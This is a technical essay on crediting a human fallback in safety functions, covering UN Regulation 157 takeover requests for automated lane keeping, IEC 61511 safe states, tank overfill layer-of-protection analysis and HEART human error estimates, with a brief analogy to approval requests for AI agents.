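The rules for approving level 3 cars show one way to limit dependence on the driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations records. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its own emergency stop.

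The system has to monitor the driver before a takeover is needed. It counts the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it has to start a "transition demand", a formal request to take over. It also starts one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

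The timing of other requests depends on the cause. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, or a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation, it has to come as soon as the system detects the problem.

For a car that travels at 130 km/h and keeps that speed until it starts to stop, the sequence looks like this:

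| Time since request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Visual signal plus a sound or vibration; built-in screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning, including vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins if the driver has not responded | 361 m |
| about 19 s | Car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

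The regulation sets the first three times. The stopping time and the distances follow from the speed and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the strongest braking the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre. Gentler braking takes longer. At 60 km/h the whole sequence covers about 200 metres.

The system keeps driving during the ten seconds. It may slow down but is normally not allowed to stop. After that, the minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane. The driver can interrupt the manoeuvre by taking over. Afterwards the system switches off, and nobody can reactivate it until the next engine start.

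This is an unusually complete no-answer default (what the system does if the person it calls does not respond in time). The regulation also limits what the driver has to prevent by requiring the system itself to brake for stationary vehicles and blocked lanes, and to perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. In normal operation, if the driver sleeps through the request, the car makes an unplanned stop on the motorway. That is still dangerous if it stops in a live lane, but less dangerous than an uncontrolled car.

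The driver matters much more after a severe failure. The regulation recognises that a system with a severe fault may no longer meet its requirements, though it must still aim for a safe handover. The car may then start to stop at once, without the ten-second wait. In these cases the manufacturer comes close to relying on the driver as ISO's note describes, so the driver's condition at that moment is important. Under the availability rules, a driver could fall asleep just after the last sign that they were available, and 55 seconds could pass before the car began to stop: 30 of monitoring, 15 of warning and 10 of transition. The car would cover almost 2 km in that time, which it can do safely provided no severe failure occurs.

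Stopping the car by default when the driver does not respond does not protect against a poor response. Taking hold of the wheel ends the takeover request only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from a gaze towards the road. But a driver who is holding the wheel can also end the request by braking harder than the system. Automatic lane keeping is then not allowed to continue, although emergency braking and other collision safeguards stay on. A startled driver who grabs the wheel and brakes this hard has responded in time, but has also cancelled the manoeuvre that would have stopped the car safely.

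### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a draft UN Regulation, No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems in general, which is not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. An assessor working on a lane keeping system today still needs Regulation 157.

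The role of the human fallback under the new rules is still under discussion. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft has the active system perform all the tactical and operational driving functions. Yet the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, refers to a "fallback user" in its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It argues that responsibility should not move to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators should define the role of the driver or fallback user in the same way everywhere. Assigning legal responsibility does not make anyone respond faster, so a manufacturer could accept full liability for a handover that often fails.

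### What an average takeover time leaves out

To defend a ten-second request, a manufacturer needs to show that few enough drivers take longer than ten seconds to take over, and an average of four seconds in experiments does not show this. Suppose two hypothetical groups both have a mean of four seconds, with times that follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. In the first group, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is one second, and about 6 drivers in 100,000 take longer than ten seconds. In the second, it is four seconds, and about 6 drivers in 100 take longer than ten seconds, a failure rate about a thousand times higher.

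A small experiment may not reveal the difference. One driver in sixteen in the more variable group misses the deadline, but a sample of 30 from that group has roughly a one in seven chance of including no late drivers. The researchers would then report a mean near four seconds and no failures.

An average takeover time can hide failures. It leaves out a driver who never wakes up, because that driver has no takeover time, and a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into the next lane lowers it. For a safety claim, the manufacturer needs to know what share of the drivers who received the request took over within the time available and then kept the car under control. The participants should also be in the state the feature permits, including reading or watching a film if drivers may do so, because quick responses from people who were watching the road don't show how drivers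 doing those things would respond.

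## Whether handing over to a person is a safe state

A car approved under Regulation 157 stops itself if the driver does not answer. Many other systems only make the call and leave the rest to whoever hears it. There is a simple argument against giving credit for such a call:

1. A safety function has to reach or keep a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event.
2. Calling a person leaves the hazard in place.
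3. So the call alone does not complete a safety function.

Suppose the petrol tank is 25 metres across and fills at 590 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises 2 cm a minute. The alarm sounds when the petrol is 60 cm below the rim. A minute later, when the operator has read the alarm, the level has risen to 58 cm below the rim. Unless something stops the flow, the tank overflows 30 minutes after the alarm.

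This objection differs from Derbyshire's, which concerns whether a person may belong to a safety instrumented system. It would hold even if the operator never missed an alarm, because the valve would still have to be closed after the operator noticed the alarm.

### How the standards describe a safe state

Under clause 10.3.1 of the guidance in Part 2 of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, engineers define the safe state by which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, and whether pumps and other rotating machines run, including the order if it matters. An operator's awareness of a problem is not one of these conditions. The wording of *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), the Indian edition of Part 1, leaves a designer more room because a safety function is only "intended" to reach or keep a safe state. A designer might argue that an alarm meets this description, since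 its purpose is ultimately to keep the tank safe.

The clause also calls for precision about the action. For a steam-heated vessel, "shut off the steam" is usually not specific enough. One plant may only need to cut the flow below 10% within a minute, while another may need tight shut-off within a few seconds.

The same clause gives alarms as an example of actions that may help operations but are not needed to prevent the hazard. Engineers should keep such actions outside the safety function, because each addition makes it harder to show that the function meets its PFD. However, clause 11.3 of Part 1 treats an alarm as part of the safety instrumented system if the plant relies on an operator to answer it by, for example, closing a valve. An assessor therefore has to find out what the operator does in response to an alarm before deciding whether it belongs to the function.

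The introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not explicitly use the concept of "fail safe", meaning a design in which a breakdown leaves the equipment in its safe condition, but it accepts such designs if they meet the relevant requirements. Saying that a system "fails safe to a human" therefore does not exempt it from those requirements. The description is also usually wrong, because an alarm that loses power falls silent, whereas a spring-loaded valve closes. For parts that do not go to the safe state when they lose power, *IS/IEC 61511-1* requires a backup supply and a way of detecting broken circuits and lost power. An assessor should ask for the same protection for any siren, pager or phone line on which a safety function depends.

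### When the call is the start of a longer function

Most engineers who credit an operator mean the whole chain from the sensor to the equipment that ends the hazard, as clause 8.2.1 describes it, and not just the alarm. This is a good answer to the objection, but it means that handing over to a person is not itself the safe state. The safe state is the closed valve, so the company has to show that the person can close it.

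Sometimes the person who takes over cannot make the process safe. If a terminal can stop a ship's pumps only by phoning the ship, the terminal operator who is alerted has to call someone else. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) call for the receiving site to be able to stop or divert a transfer itself, without relying on a remote third party or a working communications link. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of PSLG, a joint group of industry and regulators set up after the Buncefield fire, also advises against depending solely on people or systems at a remote location. Its advice is for fuel depots, but the same problem arises wherever the person called can only pass the message on.

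Responding to an alarm can also endanger the operator. In Chemical Processing's *Don't Underestimate Overfilling's Risks*, the engineer Angela Summers points out that working at the equipment usually moves the operator into the hazard zone. The design should leave time to act, to check that the action worked and to get away if it did not. Suppose a tank will overflow 30 minutes after the alarm. The operator needs eight minutes to walk from the control room to the valve, five to close it by hand, two to check it and, if it sticks, another eight to get clear. These steps take 23 minutes, so the operator has to set off within seven minutes of the alarm.

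### When a person watches a continuing hazard

Another reply is that a state is safe if its risk is tolerable, even if the process keeps running, and a warned, capable person may make the risk tolerable. The definition in *IS/IEC 61511-1* partly supports this. Under it, a process may pass through several intermediate safe states, and some safe states need continuous control for a short or an indefinite time. IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling contractors' glossary, reproduces a later ISO text which adds that some states are safer than others. On this view, a transfer could be in a safe state while an alert operator watches the level with a hand near the stop button.

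Clause 11.3.2 of *IS/IEC 61511-1* permits something similar when someone finds a dangerous fault in a part that has no backup and on which a whole safety function depends. If the function acts only on demand, the plant may keep running during the repair, as long as other measures reduce risk at least as much as the safety system did before the fault. If the repair takes longer than the reliability calculation assumed, the plant has to go to a safe state.

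A person can rarely meet that condition alone. The extra safeguard in the Chambers worksheet needed a PFD of 4.56 × 10⁻³, a risk reduction factor of about 220. An operator who fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10, and the best figure HSE gives for operators corresponds to a factor of only 100. The company could add other constraints during the repair, such as filling only tanks that have room for the whole cargo, and count the operator as one measure among several.

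The standard is stricter when the function works continuously. If a part with no backup fails dangerously, clause 11.3.3 gives no option to keep the plant running during repairs. The plant must go to a safe state, and the total time to detect the fault and act on it must be shorter than the time the hazardous event takes to develop.

This reply also assumes that the person is already watching. If someone has to be called, nobody controls the hazard until they take over, and the ISO 26262 note on driver warnings leaves the same gap. A claim that the risk is tolerable therefore needs an estimate of what can happen during the wait.

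### Risk during the waiting period

At the tank, waiting does no harm for 30 minutes, and then the petrol overflows. The operator can prevent this by closing the valve after five minutes or after 25, though the later action leaves less margin for error.

A gas leak is different, because it may ignite at any moment. Suppose the chance of ignition is 1% a minute and an operator always closes the valve after ten minutes. About 9.6% of leaks would ignite first. Almost every leak would eventually ignite if left alone, so even this operator, who never makes a mistake, provides a risk reduction factor of only about 10. Closing the valve in five minutes would double the factor to about 20. An automatic valve that always closed in ten seconds would allow about one leak in 600 to ignite.

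For this kind of hazard, the delay limits how much credit the human fallback can receive, however reliable the person is. An assessor who sees only a human error probability will miss this limit, because the operator in the example makes no errors.

### When the system has no automatic safe state

Handing over to a person may also be the best option because automatic action would be dangerous. Closing a valve quickly against a ship's pumps can send a damaging pressure surge through the pipeline, and a refinery has to send its product somewhere. The ISO text in the IADC glossary says that a state that is safe for one function may make a different accident more likely, and that engineers should take this into account when they decide how many false shutdowns to accept.

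The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board accepted that remotely operated shut-off valves may not suit tanks that are filled from a ship, a train or a refinery process. Its solution was still to automatically divert the flow, stop the pump, or both. An assessor who reads that a process has no automatic safe state should check whether the designers considered only one kind of shutdown.

Some hazards have no safe state. An airliner over the ocean cannot stop, so someone or something has to control it until it lands. If a person is the best option, that justifies using the person, but it does not make the person less likely to err. If the best available response fails one time in ten and the target allows one failure in a hundred, the design misses its target by a factor of ten. The company then has to make demands rarer, limit the harm, or not run the operation.

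### What happens if nobody answers

The Board's rule for petrol tanks is that if the operators do not act on the system's warning, or their action does not work, equipment that needs no further human intervention should stop the filling before the tank overflows. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023) likewise recommends a level gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic overfill protection system, in addition to the operator.

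The Board acknowledged that IEC 61511 does not require the protection to be automatic. It recommended automatic protection because the same operators may be running the transfer and answering the alarm, so one distraction can defeat both safeguards.

The numbers show how much the no-answer default matters. Suppose that staff open the valves to the wrong tank 0.25 times a year, as in the Chambers worksheet, and that the system can do one of three things if nobody has stopped the flow 20 minutes after the alarm:

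- It can carry on filling, in which case the tank overflows ten minutes later.
- It can hold, by cutting the flow to a tenth. The last ten minutes become 100, and if anyone is there to answer, this extra time catches six out of ten responses that would have come too late.
- It can shut down automatically, using a separate trip with a PFD of 0.01.

The figures for the hold are invented and assume that the flow reduction always works. The table gives the average time between overflows from this cause.

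| No-answer default | Operator misses 1 alarm in 10 | Operator misses half | Operator never responds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on filling | 40 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Hold at a tenth of the flow | 100 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| Shut down automatically | 4,000 years | 800 years | 400 years |

The 40-year figure is plausible. It amounts to one overflow in 2,000 fills, and the Board cites data from an American operator showing one in 3,300. The safeguards on those tanks may have been different, so the comparison shows only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

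The hold gives a slow operator more time, but petrol is still flowing into the tank, so the design still needs a default in case nobody responds before that time runs out. An AI agent that pauses for approval is also holding, and whether that is safe depends on what it has left half done.

With automatic shutdown, the trip provides most of the risk reduction. It makes overflows 100 times rarer in every column, whereas the operator in the first column makes them only 10 times rarer than an operator who never responds in time. The company may still claim that factor of 10 if the operator and the trip are independent. But if it has overestimated the operator, the worst case is an average of one overflow every 400 years, instead of one every four years without the trip.

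The operator's main job is then to avoid needless stops. By redirecting or ending the transfer in time, the operator reduces trips from one every four years per tank to one every 40. At a site with twenty tanks, that is one trip every two years instead of five a year. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls for engineers to specify any target they have for the frequency of nuisance trips, and the lower that target is, the more important this job becomes.

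Avoiding stops can also prevent accidents. If one sudden stop in 1,000 ruptured a pipe upstream, 0.25 stops a year would cause one rupture in 4,000 years. That is as often as the tank overflows with both a good operator and a trip.

The operator can earn this credit only if the time between the alarm and the trip is long enough to reach a safe state. According to Chemical Processing, an alarm that leaves less time than that is only a notice that the trip is coming. In the example, that time is 20 minutes. If the operator needs 25 minutes to find and close the wrongly opened valve, the trip always acts first, and the site belongs in the last column of the table even if the operator answers every alarm immediately.

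The default's trigger also matters. The tank's trip responds to the level, so it still works if the operator acknowledges the alarm and then closes the wrong valve. A timer that starts with the alarm and stops when someone acknowledges it would protect only against nobody acknowledging the alarm. For the same reason, the assessor should ask who can override the trip. The Board wanted the industry to develop better systems for controlling and logging overrides.

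It is often better to stop first and call the person afterwards. Under *IS/IEC 61511-1*, a safety system that has put the process in a safe state normally has to keep it there until someone resets it, and Part 2 recommends that restarting normally require a manual action. If the stopped state is safe, a slow answer costs money but does not endanger anyone. The person still has to make a safety-critical decision about restarting, but has time to make it.

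### What a claim has to specify

An assessor should expect a claim for a human fallback to name the final safe state, who or what brings it about, the risk during the wait, and the no-answer default. For the tank, a weak claim and an adequate one might look like this:

| | Weak claim | Adequate claim |
|---|---|---|
| Final safe state | Operator aware of high level | Flow into the tank stopped |
| Who or what brings it about | Operator takes appropriate action | Operator closes the inlet valve from the control panel; if that fails, the trip closes a separate valve |
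| Risk during the wait | Not stated | No overflow for 30 minutes at the highest filling rate |
| No-answer default | Alarm repeats | Trip acts 20 minutes after the alarm, whether or not anyone has acknowledged it |

The weak claim may describe the same operator and alarm, but the assessor can't test anything in it. The company can check each entry in the adequate claim on site, for example by timing the operator or measuring how long the valve takes to close.

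The timings also show when the claim is no longer valid. Chemical Processing warns that expanding production often gives operators more work and less time to respond. If the company raises the filling rate by half, the time between the alarm and the trip falls from 20 minutes to about 13. An operator who needs 15 minutes can then no longer be credited, even though the alarm, the valve and the procedure are the same.

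## Setting out the whole response and adding up its failures

Once a company has named the final safe state and who brings it about, it can estimate how often the whole response fails. A common mistake is to estimate the operator's part and forget the rest. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 studies of fuel tanks that companies had sent to HSE. Many did not state whether the figure for an alarm and its operator included the valve or pump that stops the flow. The studies of petrol deliveries by ship also left out the ship's pumps and the radios staff would use to have those pumps stopped.

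### Drawing the chain

PSLG divides an alarm function into a sensor, an annunciator (the panel or sounder that announces the alarm), an operator and a final element such as a valve. It then divides the operator's part into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. Adding the process's response at the end makes a chain of eight links.

| Link | What happens at the tank | Possible owner | One way it can fail |
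|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensor registers a high level | Instrument technician | Sensor sticks |
| Announce | Panel sounds and shows the alarm | Control engineer | Other alarms hide it |
| Notice | Operator hears or sees it | Shift manager | Nobody is in the room |
| Diagnose | Operator works out which tank is filling and why | Training manager | Operator takes it for a false alarm |
| Decide | Operator chooses to stop the transfer | Terminal manager | Operator waits for permission |
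| Act | Operator presses the button for the inlet valve | Author of the procedure | Operator picks the wrong valve |
| Final equipment | Valve closes | Mechanical technician | Valve jams half open |
| Process response | Flow stops and the level settles | Process engineer | Petrol still arrives through another line |

The owner of a link is whoever must notice when it degrades and fix it. PSLG expects a company to know how a protection layer could degrade, what to check, and how often. This is easy for a sensor, which has a test date, but harder for the decision, because operators can become reluctant to stop a ship and no one may record the change. PSLG advises caution before claiming any credit for the alarm if the operator may have to consult a supervisor before acting.

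The chain should also include the small parts. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* quotes guidance in IEC 61511 that counts everything needed for a manual action as part of the function, down to the pushbutton. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) adds any bypass or isolation valve that someone could leave in the wrong position. It cites company data on relief valves, which open by themselves when the pressure gets too high. These had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, while the chance that someone had left a neighbouring isolation valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless, was between 0.01 and 0.04. The equivalent at the tank is a technician who switches off the alarm for a test and forgets to switch it on again.

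An AI agent's request for approval has the same links. Software has to recognise that the next command is dangerous, and a notification has to reach the approver. The approver has to notice it, work out what the command would do, decide and reply. If the approver refuses, something has to block the command. The chain has no reliable final element if a refusal only sends the agent a message asking it to stop.

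### Checking the time first

A response that comes too late has failed, so the analyst should check the timing before estimating any probabilities. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Operators Hymn sheet* (2023) tells operators that their response to a safety-critical alarm must be on time, and that every such alarm needs a clear response. According to a conference paper by Kemble, the alarm management standard IEC 62682 sets the same two requirements for every alarm.

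Process safety time is the time from the detection of a deviation until the process becomes unsafe. At the tank where the petrol rises 2 cm a minute, an alarm 40 cm below the rim gives a process safety time of 20 minutes. Suppose the operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and 5 to act. The valve and pipeline then take another 3 minutes to stop the flow. The whole response takes 15 minutes, which leaves a margin of 5. The operator has to finish by minute 17 because petrol keeps flowing for 3 minutes afterwards.

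Small changes use up this margin:

| Case | Flow stops, in minutes after the first alarm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Operator closes the valve from the panel | 15 | 5 minutes |
| Another alarm elsewhere occupies the operator for 6 minutes first | 21 | 1 minute too late |
| Operator has to walk 8 minutes to the valve | 23 | 3 minutes too late |
| Operator misses the alarm and answers a second one, 20 cm below the rim | 25 | 5 minutes too late |

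The second alarm on the tank can't serve as a backup, because it sounds with only 10 minutes left and the response takes 15. It would have to be at least 30 cm below the rim to leave enough time. Even then, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article from a training firm, advises crediting only one alarm per event in most cases, because both alarms rely on the same operator. It makes an exception for a local alarm, with its own sensor, that alerts a different person, such as the driver of a truck filling the tank.

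The 15-minute estimate must also allow for a slow response. PSLG asks analysts to consider new operators, and experienced ones who have never seen this particular alarm. If 15 minutes were only the typical time, and response times followed a lognormal distribution with about two-thirds of them between 11 and 20 minutes, about one response in six would take longer than the 20 minutes available. Lateness alone would then give the alarm a PFD of about 0.17. With the alarm 60 cm below the rim and 30 minutes available, about one response in 100 would be late.

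Bridges (2017) includes a similar allowance in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, where the maximum time allowed for the response should usually be no more than half the process safety time. For the tank, that limit is 10 minutes, so the 15-minute response fails the check even though it would prevent the overflow. Lowering the alarm to 60 cm below the rim would raise the limit to 15 minutes, but in a tank 25 metres across it would reduce usable storage by about 100 cubic metres.

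Bridges also sets minimum times for deciding what to do. With a clear signal in a staffed control room and a written troubleshooting guide, the minimum is five minutes at a simple plant and ten at a complex one. Bridges gives no credit for responding to a fault that nobody has seen before. Where an operator finds problems by walking round the plant every four hours, detection alone can take that long.

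Some published examples allow less time. In one PSLG example, the flow into a tank stops five minutes after the alarm, but by Bridges's figures the decision alone would take that long. In a better PSLG example, the company times its emergency exercises and adopts a cautious response time of 10 minutes for every tank. The tank in the example fills at 2.43 metres an hour, so the company places each alarm about 40 cm below the next critical level.

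### Adding up the failure probabilities

If the response is fast enough, the analyst can estimate how often it fails. The chain works only if every link works, so its PFD is close to the sum of the failure probabilities of the links. PSLG gives this rule for hardware, and the person adds one more term:

PFD of the chain ≈ sensor + alarm display + person + valve

With illustrative figures, the failure probabilities add up to 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.075, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 13. The 0.05 for the person covers failures to notice, diagnose, decide and act, and needs its own evidence.

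The sum slightly overstates the risk because it counts two links failing on the same occasion as two failures. If the links fail independently, the PFD is one minus the product of their success probabilities, which is 0.0736. If a single power cut disables both the panel and the valve, their failures overlap even more, so the sum still overstates the risk. Shared causes are more dangerous between separate protection layers, because the analyst multiplies their PFDs.

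The hardware figures depend on how often technicians test the equipment, because a broken sensor can go unnoticed until the next test. If a sensor fails dangerously 0.02 times a year and technicians test it once a year, a fault lasts half a year on average, so the PFD is 0.02 × ½ = 0.01, plus a small allowance for repairs. If the company tests the sensor and a similar valve only every three years, each has a PFD of 0.03 and the chain's total rises to 0.115. This formula does not work for people because, as PSLG points out, a person has a probability of failing each time the task comes up, not a failure rate over time as equipment does.

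With a person who fails one time in ten, the total is 0.125 and the factor is 8. Even a claim of 10, the most a company can make without following IEC 61511, is then too high. HSE's figure for an operator in a well-designed system is also 0.1, so the customary claim of 10 for an alarm requires either a better operator or hardware that never fails. Chambers and colleagues found that the studies usually assigned a PFD of 0.1 to the tank gauging hardware and an error probability of 0.1 to the operator's response. Both figures came from tables in the standard, without supporting evidence. If both are right for the same chain, its PFD is about 0.2 and its factor is only about 5.

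The conference paper *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* treats the hardware's PFD as a lower limit for the whole alarm layer. In its example calculations, the hardware contributes 0.045 if the alarm runs through the plant's ordinary control system and 0.024, almost the same as the 0.025 in the tank example, if the hardware meets a SIL. The table gives the risk reduction factor for different combinations.

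| Person's failure probability | Ordinary hardware (0.045) | Tank example (0.025) | Perfect hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 29 | 100 |
| Never fails | 22 | 40 | No limit |

A company with a chain like the tank's would gain more from better alarms and training than from better equipment. Halving the person's failure probability raises the factor from 13 to 20, while halving every hardware failure probability raises it only to 16.

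SIL 2 requires a PFD below 0.01. Even with perfect hardware, the person would have to fail less than once in 100 times, and less often still with real hardware, which also fails. If the sensor, display and valve together had a PFD of 0.005, the person would have to fail less than once in 200 times. PSLG supports the advice in EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, that nobody should claim SIL 2 or higher for a function that includes an operator's response.

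### From the chain to an overflow frequency

Suppose staff send petrol to the wrong tank once in ten years, or 0.1 demands a year. With this chain, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075 times a year, or about once in 130 years. If the company's target is once in 1,000 years, another layer must reduce the frequency by a further factor of about 7.5. An independent automatic trip with a PFD of 0.1 would reduce it to about once in 1,300 years.

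If the operator failed one time in ten, the tank would overflow once in 80 years and the remaining factor would be 12.5. The company would then have to design the trip as a SIL 1 function. Whether IEC 61511 applies to the trip therefore depends on whether the operator's failure probability is taken as 0.05 or 0.1.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the usual way of recording such a case. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and Bridges and Dowell were the principal authors of the first textbook, published in 2001. Each record covers one cause and one consequence, and for the tank it might look like this:

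| Entry | Value | Evidence a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: petrol sent to the wrong tank | 0.1 a year | Number of transfers and records of past errors |
| Layer: alarm, operator and valve | 0.075 | Timed drills, equipment tests, the basis for the person's figure |
| Overflow frequency with this layer | 0.0075 a year | The multiplication |
| Target | 0.001 a year | The company's risk criteria |
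| Remaining factor | 7.5 | A description of the layer that will supply it |

PSLG expects the record to be detailed enough for an outsider to follow the analysis, including the reasons for the human reliability figure. The record should also state assumptions about how the site operates, such as how much of the time the tanks are filling, so that someone can later check whether they still hold.

The analyst repeats this for every cause, adds up the results and compares the total with the target. If the alarm reads the same gauge that controls the filling, it cannot sound when that gauge sticks dangerously. If this happens once in 50 years, it adds 0.02 overflows a year. The total becomes 0.0275 a year, or about once in 36 years, and the remaining factor rises from 7.5 to 27.5. A good alarm chain for one cause can therefore have little effect on the overall risk.

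### How far to trust the result

Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty in each input to a LOPA at a factor of ten in either direction, so the result can be accurate only to within an order of magnitude at best. They also doubt that the errors will cancel, because the same management is responsible for the training, the tests and the repairs. A site that neglects its drills probably neglects its sensors as well. If demands at the tank were three times as frequent as the company assumed, and the chain failed three times as often, the tank would overflow once in 15 years instead of once in 130.

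The company should therefore treat the remaining factor of 7.5 as 10 and check how the result changes when its assumptions change. PSLG calls for such a sensitivity analysis, but Chambers and colleagues found only one among their 15 studies, and it varied a single input. Comparisons are more dependable than the absolute figures. Even if every hardware figure in the tank's chain doubled, the person would still be the largest single contributor to its PFD.

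Bridges and colleagues support their scepticism with figures from nuclear power. Licensing calculations put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, but Bridges and colleagues count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, about 1,000 times the predicted rate. The comparison is loose because it compares reactors worldwide with calculations made for licensing. Three of the eight accidents are also unpublished, so readers cannot check them. The other five alone still give a rate more than 500 times the prediction.

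They conclude that a calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year is meaningless. The explosion frequency in the Chambers worksheet is well below that level. It is about 220 times its target, so the site would still need another safeguard if the figure were off by a factor of ten. But an error of that size could change the requirement for that safeguard from SIL 2 to SIL 1 or SIL 3.

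## Estimating and testing how often the person fails

In the tank's alarm chain, the person accounted for 0.05 of a total PFD of 0.075, twice as much as the sensor, display and valve together. An analyst can take the person's failure probability from a published table, calculate it with a human reliability analysis (HRA), or measure it in drills.

### Look-up values

The worked LOPA example in Part 3 of IEC 61511 (2003 edition) gives typical PFDs of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, 0.01 to 0.0001 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. An operator who sees a petrol tank about to overflow is both trained and stressed, so the last two entries each partly apply, although they differ by a factor of at least 50. The entry for alarms is the right one here, and claiming 0.01 because "our operators are trained" is a mistake.

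*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a paper on independent protection layers (IPLs), allows an analyst to use the figure of 0.1 without calculation if the response meets four conditions. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act; there must be explicit criteria and instructions for the response; one person must be able to carry it out alone; and the operator must be able to see whether the action is working. The tank's operator has 17 minutes before it is too late to close the valve, which only just meets the first condition. If the operator also has to phone the ship, the response fails the third condition, and the company needs a calculation or drills.

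Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, give 20 minutes as the usual time limit for a PFD of 0.1, but note that some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes if the whole response takes place in a control room. A claim of 0.01 usually requires more than 40 minutes, a full HRA and better equipment.

A failure probability of 0.1 assumes a very well-run site, though many people treat it as a cautious default. Bridges and Clark expect about 0.05 if a site has optimised everything that affects its operators, and round it up to 0.1. In their 2026 paper, Bridges and colleagues put the limit under excellent control at one failure in ten "or a little better". A site with tired operators and outdated instructions should expect a higher figure, and an assessor should ask what makes a site good enough to claim 0.1.

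### Calculating the figure with HEART

According to the consultancy Risktec (2022), HSE reviewed 35 HRA tools in 2009 and found 17 potentially useful for major hazards. HPOG's industry briefing note *Human reliability analysis* divides the techniques into those that start from data and those that start from expert judgement, though both need some judgement. In its general advice on human factors, HSE considers a qualitative assessment enough for most industries and a quantitative one appropriate for some major hazards.

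The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the engineer J. C. Williams introduced in 1985, is one of the simplest. The analyst first chooses the generic task that best matches the real one. Each has a nominal error probability, meaning the probability under good conditions. The analyst then picks the "error-producing conditions" that apply, such as a shortage of time. Each condition has a maximum effect, which is the most it can multiply the error probability by. Finally, the analyst judges how much of that effect is present, as a proportion from 0 to 1. The formula is:

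HEP = nominal probability × product of [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1]

The product has one bracket for each condition. The bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition changes nothing, and it equals the full effect when the proportion is 1.

Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the original tables. The generic tasks are:

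| Code | Generic task, shortened | Nominal probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| B | Change or restore a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| C | Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| D | Fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
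| E | Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
| F | Change or restore a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| G | Completely familiar, well-designed task that experts do several times an hour, with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
| H | Respond correctly to system commands, with an automated supervisor that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 |
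| M | Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 |

There are 38 conditions. Those most likely to affect a person answering an alarm include:

| Condition | Maximum effect |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation that is important but rare or new | ×17 |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | ×11 |
| Signal that is hard to pick out from the background | ×10 |
| Information that people can too easily suppress or override | ×9 |
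| No obvious way to reverse an unintended action | ×8 |
| Too much information at once | ×6 |
| Difference between the perceived and the real risk | ×4 |
| Operator inexperience | ×3 |
| Instruments unreliable enough for people to notice | ×1.6 |

Suppose the tank's operator follows a written procedure to stop the transfer, which is task F. The analyst judges that time is moderately short, with a proportion of 0.4, and that the situation is slightly unfamiliar, with a proportion of 0.1. The calculation is:

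- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6
- HEP: 0.003 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.039, or about 0.04

The published range for task F runs from 0.0008 to 0.007, so the result could lie between 0.01 and 0.09 even if the analyst has judged both conditions perfectly. A second analyst who set the proportions at 0.6 and 0.3 would get 0.12. The method provides no way to tell which analyst is right, but only the first analyst's result would support a risk reduction factor of 10.

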